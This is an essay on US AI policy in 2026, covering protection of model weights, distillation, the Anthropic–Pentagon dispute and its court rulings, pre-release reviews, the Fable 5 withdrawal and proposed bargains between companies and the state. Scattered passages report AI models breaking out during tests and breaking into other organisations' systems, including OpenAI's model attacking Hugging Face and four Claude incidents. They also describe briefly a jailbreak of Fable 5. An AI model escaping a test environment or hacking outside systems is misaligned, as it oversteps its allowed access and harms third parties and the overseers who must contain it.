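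Protecting model weights is also a weakest-link problem. Suppose three laboratories have models of about the same quality and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If one laboratory spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 1%, the chance for the country falls only to 20%, since a thief can still try the other two. The careful laboratory pays for the improvement and may move more slowly than its competitors. This is a good argument for a common security standard.

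Private companies have a limited ability to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing their models, but the government has been slow to help. The White House's Action Plan called for help with security in July 2025, and in 2026 IFP was still recommending that CAISI and the National Security Agency write guidelines for protecting weights.

### State intelligence and vetting

Buchanan and Collins propose several kinds of help, and warnings about foreign hacking attempts are the easiest to defend. The warnings would put little burden on the companies, and only government agencies can supply them, though the agencies might hesitate to reveal what they know.

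Companies also need to warn one another, since a distiller whom Anthropic blocks can move to OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a way to coordinate. IFP says that antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, could discourage them from sharing information about attacks. It recommends legal protection for this sharing. Only the government can grant that protection, and doing so would cost almost nothing.

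Because spies are rare, vetting can flag far more innocent researchers than spies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five out of 5,000 researchers are passing on secrets. A check that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag four spies and about 250 innocent people. A company could investigate them all discreetly, but if it refused to hire them, it would lose about 250 innocent researchers to stop four spies.

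Chinese researchers would probably bear most of this suspicion, and American AI research relies heavily on them. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the Trump administration could squander the lead by pushing these researchers out of the country. Those who leave can legally take years of experience with them, and Chinese laboratories would be glad to have it. Monitoring who opens and copies sensitive files would avoid much of this harm, because it applies to everyone and is based on what people do. It would also have been more likely to catch Ding.

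### Security standards

IFP wants government agencies to build a data centre at security level 4 or 5, which could hold especially sensitive models in an emergency. It cites RAND's estimate that a small trial version would cost $37–50 million and a larger one $277–345 million. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $25 billion, so even the larger version would be small by the industry's standards, and the estimate doesn't show what it would cost to protect an entire frontier developer.

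Lost time may be the larger drawback of strict security. Researchers work faster when they can use the newest model freely, but strict security limits access, adds approvals and slows experiments. If such rules slowed American laboratories by 10%, the laboratories would lose 1.2 months of progress in a year. If a theft would wipe out a 6.5-month lead, the rules would, on average, save more time than they lost only if they cut the chance of theft that year by more than about 18 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6.5).

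That calculation leaves out what the thief might do with the model, which could matter more than the lost months for a system as good at hacking as Mythos. It also leaves out a benefit to the companies. IFP notes that a highly secure facility would reduce the risk of a model breaking out during tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 before attacking Hugging Face. A standard could start with the few models whose theft would be most dangerous, without restricting ordinary research. If a model could do AI research by itself, the case for strict protection would be much stronger, because the thief's gain might be permanent.

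### Limits on access

Companies can also make their models harder to copy by checking customers' identities, hiding more of each answer or delaying release. All of these measures inconvenience honest customers, and hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for outside researchers to study how it reached its answer. Anthropic has started charging for requests that Claude refuses on suspicion of distillation, so wrongly suspected customers will pay for answers they don't receive.

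Determined copiers will still find ways to obtain a model's outputs. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude, where some sellers also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that such purchases are harder to stop than direct attacks. A coding model also has to show users the code it writes, even if the company hides the model's reasoning.

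The US government can penalize foreign companies that American developers can't reach. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that Congress hadn't passed by mid-November. Hansen also wants the Commerce Department to put the laboratories involved on its Entity List, which would restrict American exports to them. Such penalties could make distillation riskier for a large company such as Alibaba, which does business worldwide. But China has threatened countermeasures, and a start-up that already has trouble getting American chips has less to lose.

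Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions. This is good advice for broad rules, which might restrict the many developers who use distillation legitimately. Companies have less reason to wait, since they can drop a defence that doesn't work.

Hindustan Times suggests that American laboratories may come to regret shutting their rivals out, and some Chinese researchers already doubt that relying on distillation is wise. If copying has let Chinese laboratories put off developing their own training methods, ending it would give them a reason to start. They would probably fall further behind for a year or two, but after that American companies would have less influence over how fast China's AI improves.

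## Who decides when a company and the government disagree

The grand bargain would make companies and the government depend more on each other, and several disputes in 2026 tested whether either could safely rely on the other. The disputes involved three powers: refusing a particular use of an AI model, deciding when an AI model goes on sale, and forcing a company to supply one. In the private-sector model, companies can refuse uses and choose release dates unless a law restricts them, and the government can compel supply only in limited circumstances.

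### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Claude was the only AI tool permitted in classified settings until spring 2026.

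Claude Gov, the version for government agencies, had looser rules than the commercial version. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how much harm a mistake could do. Better models could remove that objection. On surveillance, the company also argued that existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people that its staff could never combine by hand but an AI could.

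Both bans were only promises in a contract. Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't alter it, switch it off or see what anyone asked it.

### From negotiation to blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other suppliers would never have a veto over the military. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

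Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon, Google and Nvidia from selling it cloud computing or chips. The formal designation in March was narrower and applied to military systems and contractors' work on them.

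The Pentagon kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, emailed Amodei that they were "very close". American forces used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and the National Security Agency (NSA) began using Mythos in April. These dealings make it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage. They are still consistent with a milder distrust, because an army can need a supplier it no longer trusts during the months it takes to replace it.

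### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. By early May, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection had agreed to let the military use their models in classified systems. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because several private companies were competing for the work.

OpenAI says its contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound much like the ones over which Anthropic lost its contract. Yet Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract allow any lawful use.

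OpenAI's wording may forbid only what the law already forbids, or the Pentagon may have cared less about the limits than about who interprets them. OpenAI's summary of its contracts doesn't show which is true. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater," but he had just lost the business to OpenAI.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

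| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

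In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's case relied entirely on a four-page memo by Michael. The government had largely abandoned the memo's central claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military was using it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was about trust. Michael had written that the risk had grown because Anthropic was "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin concluded that the government was illegally punishing the company for its speech. She also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, but accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from anyone it liked.

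The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In September the majority held that a company "manipulates" a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive makes no difference under Section 4713, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges said they had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

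Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it. Otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. National Law Review adds that even a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay might qualify for blacklisting.

The different wording of the laws explains much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about what had happened. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the D.C. majority saw a contract dispute, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and acted only when the company refused the new terms. That timing is good evidence that the refusal caused the break, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from customers and suppliers in unrelated business, or why Michael's memo complained about the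 press. Anger at the company's public criticism could have made the penalty harsher without causing the dispute.

The D.C. majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Lin's order points out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Those tests should catch a model that refuses routine work. The government's concern is strongest for a model that refuses only in some rare battlefield situation, because testing is less likely to catch it.

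On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has overturned pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

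In late November the petition was still pending and the military ban on Anthropic remained in force. The ban doesn't cover the rest of the government, and the administration is divided about the company. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Michael said in November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions go well beyond the two in the court record, and he may have meant Anthropic's stricter commercial terms.

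### Whether a supplier should be able to refuse

The main argument for the government is democratic accountability, because voters elect the president and Congress but not Amodei. Commanders would also have to keep track of what they could use each model for if every AI company set its own rules for military use. Michael says Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone them when it needed an exception. An officer under missile attack would not have time to get a company's permission.

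Anthropic can reply that declining to sell something is different from commanding an army. The company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also knows more than its customers about where its model fails, and a government that punishes suppliers for objecting may hear fewer honest warnings.

The strength of each argument depends on how many good suppliers there are. Anthropic's refusal was close to a veto when Claude was the only model on classified networks, but it was closer to an ordinary business decision once there were seven alternatives. If one company pulled far ahead, for instance by having the only model that could find software flaws as well as Mythos does, its refusal would matter much more and the government would have a stronger reason to override it.

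Congress could take much of this decision away from both sides. If it passed a law on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, companies would have less reason to write their own rules, and elected politicians would set the limits. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

### The June orders

In 2026 the government also became more involved in deciding when the public gets a new model. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. President Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on 21 May but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had phoned to argue that the order's 90-day review would slow American companies in their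 competition with China. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June allows a review of up to 30 days.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the NSA's director decide which models are good enough at hacking to need a review. Developers may then give the government access to a model before they share it with other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. The order states that this part does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

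On 5 June Trump also signed a memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI. It directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. But "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the review system as substantial despite its voluntary form, and The Cairo Review says several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access whether or not a rule requires it. A company that wants federal contracts and export licences has good reason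 to take part.

A 30-day review probably reduces the United States' lead very little, because Chinese developers also have to wait longer to learn from the new model. The American developer loses at most a month's extra sales, and less if it spends the time preparing the launch. The complaint about a 90-day review is weaker for the same reasons, though investors would care more about losing three months of sales.

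### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after saying it was not making permits compulsory, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already on sale. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says the directive arrived on 12 June, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5. The directive used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, the directive did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

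Anthropic says the government gave no details in writing. The company believes the order was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic says this turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything under that standard.

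This is only one side's account, and officials may have had classified evidence. A jailbreak that looks minor in a demonstration may also work for more harmful requests. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon Web Services had reportedly alerted the government. A cloud provider can notice misuse that officials would miss, but Amazon also develops its own models, so its warnings need independent checks.

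The restriction was temporary, and its direct effect on the American lead was probably small. A longer one could have slowed research as well as sales, because American laboratories employ many people from abroad. The episode also showed that nobody had clearly settled in law who could withdraw a model, on what evidence, or how a company could appeal. Anthropic, which supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, says officials should use that power only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

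OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but had released it by the time Kimi K3 appeared in mid-July. A request is less drastic than an order, but it is harder to check because there is no order for a court to review. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that agrees to a request shares the government's concern or fears the consequences of refusing.

### The cryptography request

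In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers secret. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses that their models had found.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

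The NSA's concern was reasonable, because criminals could use a published weakness before banks and governments had replaced the affected software. But the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may also want some weaknesses to stay secret. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Chinese models are only months behind, so a pause at two American companies might do little good unless people used the time to repair the affected systems.

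### What the law lets the government compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The Biden administration used the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report safety-test results. Hegseth's threat went much further, because he wanted to use the Act to change the terms on which a company supplied its model.

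Regulations under the Act allow a company to reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two bans were part of those terms. The government could have answered that the bans were only written terms, so the government was ordering the same model that the Pentagon already had. Hegseth didn't carry out the threat, so neither argument was tested.

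Even a successful order might not have been useful for long. At the current gap, Chinese developers would need six or seven months to match a model the government obtained this way. To get the next model, the government would need the company's researchers, who can resign. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their support suggests that forced military work would be unpopular at more than one company.

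The government can always buy from someone else. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the government can also stop its contractors from using a supplier's products in military work. It can't use either supply-chain law to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with that supplier.

Export law is the government's fastest tool. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so an order about foreign nationals could apply inside Anthropic's own offices. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Fable 5 directive an escalation and says companies may now need to check their users' nationality. It isn't clear how far the power extends, because the Commerce Department had earlier advised that renting out computing power was a service rather than an export, and using a model over the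 internet looks similar.

### Depending on each other

Economists call this a hold-up problem. Once one side has invested in a relationship, the other can demand better terms, and fear of this can discourage people from investing. Suppose a company would spend $100 million adapting its model for classified networks and would earn $200 million from the contract. If a dispute with the government would cost it $1 billion in other business, the contract is worth taking only if the chance of a dispute is below 10%. The military has a similar problem if it plans around a model whose next version may come with new conditions.

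Seven companies still signed classified agreements with the Pentagon within about two months of Anthropic's designation. The punishment may even have made them more willing to sign, if they saw what could happen to them if they refused. Anthropic also survived. It had warned the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, but investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. A smaller company that sold mainly to the government might have gone bankrupt.

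The government can protect itself against a company's refusal by using several suppliers and agreeing on permitted uses before it depends on a model. Companies can't protect themselves against government punishment this way, because there is only one federal government, so they need clear laws and courts that act quickly. Anthropic waited almost six months for a final ruling in San Francisco and longer in Washington.

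Private firms can refuse the government, which limits how far it can rely on them, although competition makes this manageable. The improvised decision on Fable 5 was mainly a government failure, since officials had known for months that models with strong hacking skills were coming. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 couldn't give companies a legal right of appeal.

### Whether foreign customers will leave

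The Cairo Review warns that unpredictable intervention makes open-weight models more attractive abroad, particularly Chinese ones. A foreign bank that built its software on Fable 5 lost access to it overnight because of an order from Washington. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and nobody can withdraw one once the bank has downloaded it.

The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that customers are leaving for this reason. Foreign companies already had reasons to choose Chinese models, including price and the freedom to modify them. Companies that fear Washington can instead choose a model from Mistral, a French developer, or an American open-weight model. Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told Buntz that European companies and governments might feel more comfortable with a European supplier as AI becomes a matter of national security. The AI critic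 Gary Marcus expected trust to collapse if Washington went on to buy shares in AI companies. Both statements are predictions, and Koser works in the industry.

The Fable 5 shutdown is a fairly good test of whether fear of Washington drives foreign customers away, because American and foreign customers lost the model at the same time. If foreign customers later cut their spending on American models much more than American customers did, that fear would be a likely reason. Many foreign customers might just keep a Chinese model as a backup, which would cost American companies little until the next shutdown. One short interruption probably won't change many long-term plans, but repeated ones could.

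## Proposals for a bargain between companies and the state

In a bargain, a company agrees to do something if the state does something in return, and each can withhold its part if the other fails to deliver. With a subsidy, the state pays for an activity it wants and asks for little else. A regulation applies to a company whether or not the company gets anything for obeying. In a voluntary pledge, a company promises to act without the state owing it anything, and nobody can enforce the promise.

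The distinction between a bargain, a rule and a pledge matters most when a company breaks one. The state can withdraw its help from a company that breaks a bargain and fine one that breaks a rule, but it can do little more than complain about a broken pledge.

### What each side would give

| Proposal | What the state would give | What companies would give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buchanan and Collins | Faster approval for power projects, visas for researchers, help against foreign spies | Help with military and intelligence uses of AI, more safety testing with CAISI |
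| Institute for Progress | Fast permits and help with financing power plants for very large data centres | Security strong enough to stop leading state hackers |
| Atlantic Council | Research money, reform of immigration and permitting | Early warning of new capabilities, clear safeguards |
| CNAS | Infrastructure approvals, government contracts, clear liability law | Disclosure of severe risks, basic security |

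Buchanan and Collins propose the loosest terms. They admit that grand bargains "often work better as tag lines than as policy", and they expect constant renegotiation because the technology and the leading companies keep changing. Their one firm condition is that companies working with the government on national security should meet strict security standards, as other defence contractors do. They don't explain what either side would lose by failing to keep its commitments.

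One precedent cited for such a bargain is Ford's production of the B-24 Liberator bomber in the Second World War, which earned Ford revenue and supplied the military with aircraft it badly needed. But Ford was selling a specified product for money, so both sides could tell whether the other had delivered. It is much harder to say how much advice a company should give the Pentagon in return for a power line or a thousand visas.

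Companies also want limits on how the government uses AI. Buchanan and Collins cite as a model for cooperation a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, which told agencies to use more AI for national security but ruled out uses such as domestic surveillance. They call these protections essential to earning developers' trust. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over similar limits in 2026. But a memorandum is a weak basis for such an important term, because the next president can cancel it.

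The Institute for Progress made a more specific proposal in early 2025. Its "Special Compute Zones" would let companies quickly build data centres of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest AI clusters at the time. The government would choose sites where building is easiest, such as federal land and the grounds of coal plants about to close. It would speed up permits, partly by using the Defense Production Act, and help finance new kinds of power plant whose costs are too uncertain for many investors. In return, developers and data-centre operators would have to invest in much stronger security. Every developer that wanted a site would face the same requirement, so meeting it would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

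Companies might find this attractive. On the Carnegie estimate, a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt data centre $543 million, or about $27 billion when scaled to 5 gigawatts. The scaled figure is rough, because one enormous site isn't quite the same as fifty small ones. RAND estimated that a highly secure trial data centre would cost at most $345 million. Even if protecting a full-size site cost ten times that, a company would benefit from accepting the security rules if it could then open a year sooner.

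The offer loses value if companies can get power quickly in other ways, for example from their own gas turbines, or if the government gives fast permits to everybody, as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan set out to do. The country still gains from faster construction, so this isn't a reason to keep permits slow, but it suggests that the government may need a separate rule on security instead of offering permits in exchange for it.

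President Biden had tried a version of this exchange in January 2025, with an executive order that opened federal land to AI data centres and set some security requirements. The Institute for Progress thought the requirements too weak and the help with permits incomplete. It also objected to the order allowing only clean energy, because gas would have to supply much of the power in the near term. Each extra condition may serve a good purpose, but it also makes a company more likely to build elsewhere.

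The CNAS proposal relies more on making safety profitable than on a deal. It would require companies to tell the government about certain severe risks, particularly in models they use only internally. Liability laws would settle in advance who pays when AI causes harm. Insurers could then charge careless companies more, and government buyers could favour safer products. In the part most like a bargain, officials would attach basic safety and security conditions to infrastructure approvals.

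Liability can change a company's decision even if it covers only some of the harm. A company that would lose $2 billion from a theft won't spend $1 billion on a security measure that cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, because the expected saving is only $400 million. If the company were also liable for $3 billion of other people's losses, the expected saving would be 20% of $5 billion, or $1 billion, enough to break even. Any liability above $3 billion would make the measure worthwhile.

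Liability works best when victims can prove their losses, as a hospital could if criminals hacked it with a model's help. A shrinking American lead over China doesn't give anyone grounds to sue. Insurers also have few past cases to help them price a rare disaster, and many avoid covering attacks by foreign states. Government purchasing has limits too. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million. A contract of that size would be only 0.4% of OpenAI's annual revenue, so a federal contract alone probably won't persuade a large developer to change what it sells to everyone else.

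The Atlantic Council commission, which worked from October 2025 to June 2026, describes its recommendations as "directional rather than prescriptive". It wants more federal research money, a modern grid and partnerships through which officials would learn about dangerous new capabilities early. It doesn't make any of these conditional on another, so its plan is more a national strategy than a bargain. It also proposes a national AI scorecard to track progress in areas such as talent, energy and security, which would help the two sides of any bargain hold each other to their promises.

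The Carnegie study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues proposes a coalition with allies, which would bring foreign governments into the bargain. A host country can offer power and quick permits, while the United States can offer chips and the newest models. CNAS similarly wants access to American technology to depend on whether other countries' policies fit American security interests. Such a deal might be easier to enforce than a domestic one, at least in peacetime, because each side could cut off something the other needs.

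### The railway analogy

Buchanan and Collins suggest that AI should "perhaps evolve as the American railroads did in the 1800s". In their account, companies did most of the building and the government handled permits and safety standards. They reject nuclear weapons as a model for AI because the state controlled them so strictly.

Railways are in some ways a better comparison for AI companies than nuclear weapons, which had one customer. Railways and AI companies both sell to the public, raise enormous sums from investors, and need land and often the cooperation of several states.

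But the government did far more for the railways than organise permits. In 1862 Congress promised the Union Pacific and Central Pacific companies public land and government loans for every mile of the first transcontinental line. By the time Congress stopped making land grants to railways in 1871, it had committed roughly 130 million acres, an area larger than California. As their side of the bargain, railways that received land had to carry troops and government freight at reduced rates, usually about half price, and some of these discounts lasted until the 1940s.

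The companies building the transcontinental railroad received land and loans only as they finished each stretch of track. This protected the government from builders who might take the money and build nothing. But it rewarded length more than quality, so the companies had a reason to build hastily and choose longer routes. A government that gave AI companies power in return for hiring auditors could have a similar problem, since it is easier to count auditors than to tell whether they find anything.

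The railways also show how a bargain can corrupt the people who supervise it. Insiders at the Union Pacific used Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they controlled, to charge the railway inflated prices. One of them, Congressman Oakes Ames, sold Crédit Mobilier shares cheaply to other members of Congress, which became a national scandal in 1872. A bargain with AI companies carries the same danger if the officials who set a company's terms can profit from its success.

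Buchanan and Collins make the government's safety rules sound more timely than they were. Congress didn't require air brakes and automatic couplers until 1893, 24 years after the transcontinental line opened, and by then thousands of railway workers had died or been injured coupling cars by hand. Railway companies deserve much of the credit for standard track gauges. Congress chose the gauge for the transcontinental line, but southern railways agreed among themselves to change theirs in 1886. Farmers and other customers had to campaign for years against unfair freight rates. In 1887 Congress created a commission to oversee rates, but it didn't give the commission effective power to set them until 1906.

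Building first and regulating afterwards is riskier for frontier AI than it was for railways. Congress could regulate railways decades after they were built because they stayed in place, but no later American law can bring back a model's weights once someone steals them or a company publishes them. Railways also had no foreign competitor that could copy them within months.

The history of the railways supports a different lesson from the one Buchanan and Collins draw. The United States got its railways through expensive public help, and they became safe and fairly priced only after Congress overrode the companies. Buchanan and Collins did offer the analogy with a "perhaps" and admit that the collaboration wasn't perfect. They also accept that if a single person could use AI to cause a catastrophe, the government might have to consider sweeping regulation, even if that slowed innovation.

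### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, weren't among them.

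The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. They will monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also check the controls.
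4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The promise about hacking was a response to real failures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems. Another internal team might not have helped if executives could ignore it too. Executives would find it harder to withhold concerns from a board committee that hears directly from the team and the auditor.

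The accord had no deadlines at first. Officials met the six companies on 3 December and set some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. The companies committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker promise that they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

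Under the accord, each company can choose its own auditor, whose findings go to the company's board, not to the public or a government agency. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and that there is no single way of testing, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets standards and penalties for financial audits.

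The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes parts of the accord, and in them the government promises the companies nothing. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies may reasonably have hoped that signing would help them avoid regulation, but the accord allows that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord is therefore a voluntary pledge, and any exchange behind it was unspoken.

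*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a change of direction between June and September. Under the June order, the government would do some of the checking by examining new models before release, whereas in September companies were left to police themselves. Both arrangements were voluntary.

Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg thought it significant that every major American laboratory had made the same commitments. That is the best argument for the accord, because a company can be more careful without losing ground if its competitors are being careful too. But a company can rely on this only if it can see that its competitors are being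 careful.

### National champions

In November the Wall Street Journal reported a separate government plan to name more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*, the companies could get faster export licences, government support abroad and access to federal financing. The aim was to persuade foreign customers to buy American AI instead of Chinese AI.

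On 16 November the Commerce Department named 33 consortia, or groups of companies, for its American SI Exports Program. It goes back to the Action Plan of July 2025, which included export packages for allies (CBS News, *White House unveils U.S. strategic plan on AI. Here's what it includes*). The national champions scheme is probably the same program, because the benefits match and the Commerce Department runs both, although Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, treats the champions as a separate announcement still to come.

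Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists the conditions for groups applying to the program. Each group has to supply everything a customer needs, from chips and data systems to models, security and applications. No member may be in China or under Chinese control. The government presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51% of the hardware, by value, comes from the United States. Applicants also have to name a target market and the foreign competitors they would face there.

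The department received 78 applications, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The 33 successful groups have 19 lead companies, because some companies lead more than one group. On 30 November the department opened a second route for companies that want help with a single deal and can't supply a complete package. This makes the programme more open than the phrase "national champions" suggests.

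The export programme is more like a bargain than the accord is, because companies have to meet conditions and get something in return. But the government's promises are weak. Selection doesn't come with an export contract, and the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration offers "priority consideration" on export controls and "facilitated access" to financing. Priority also helps less if most large exporters have it, because they will mainly be waiting behind one another.

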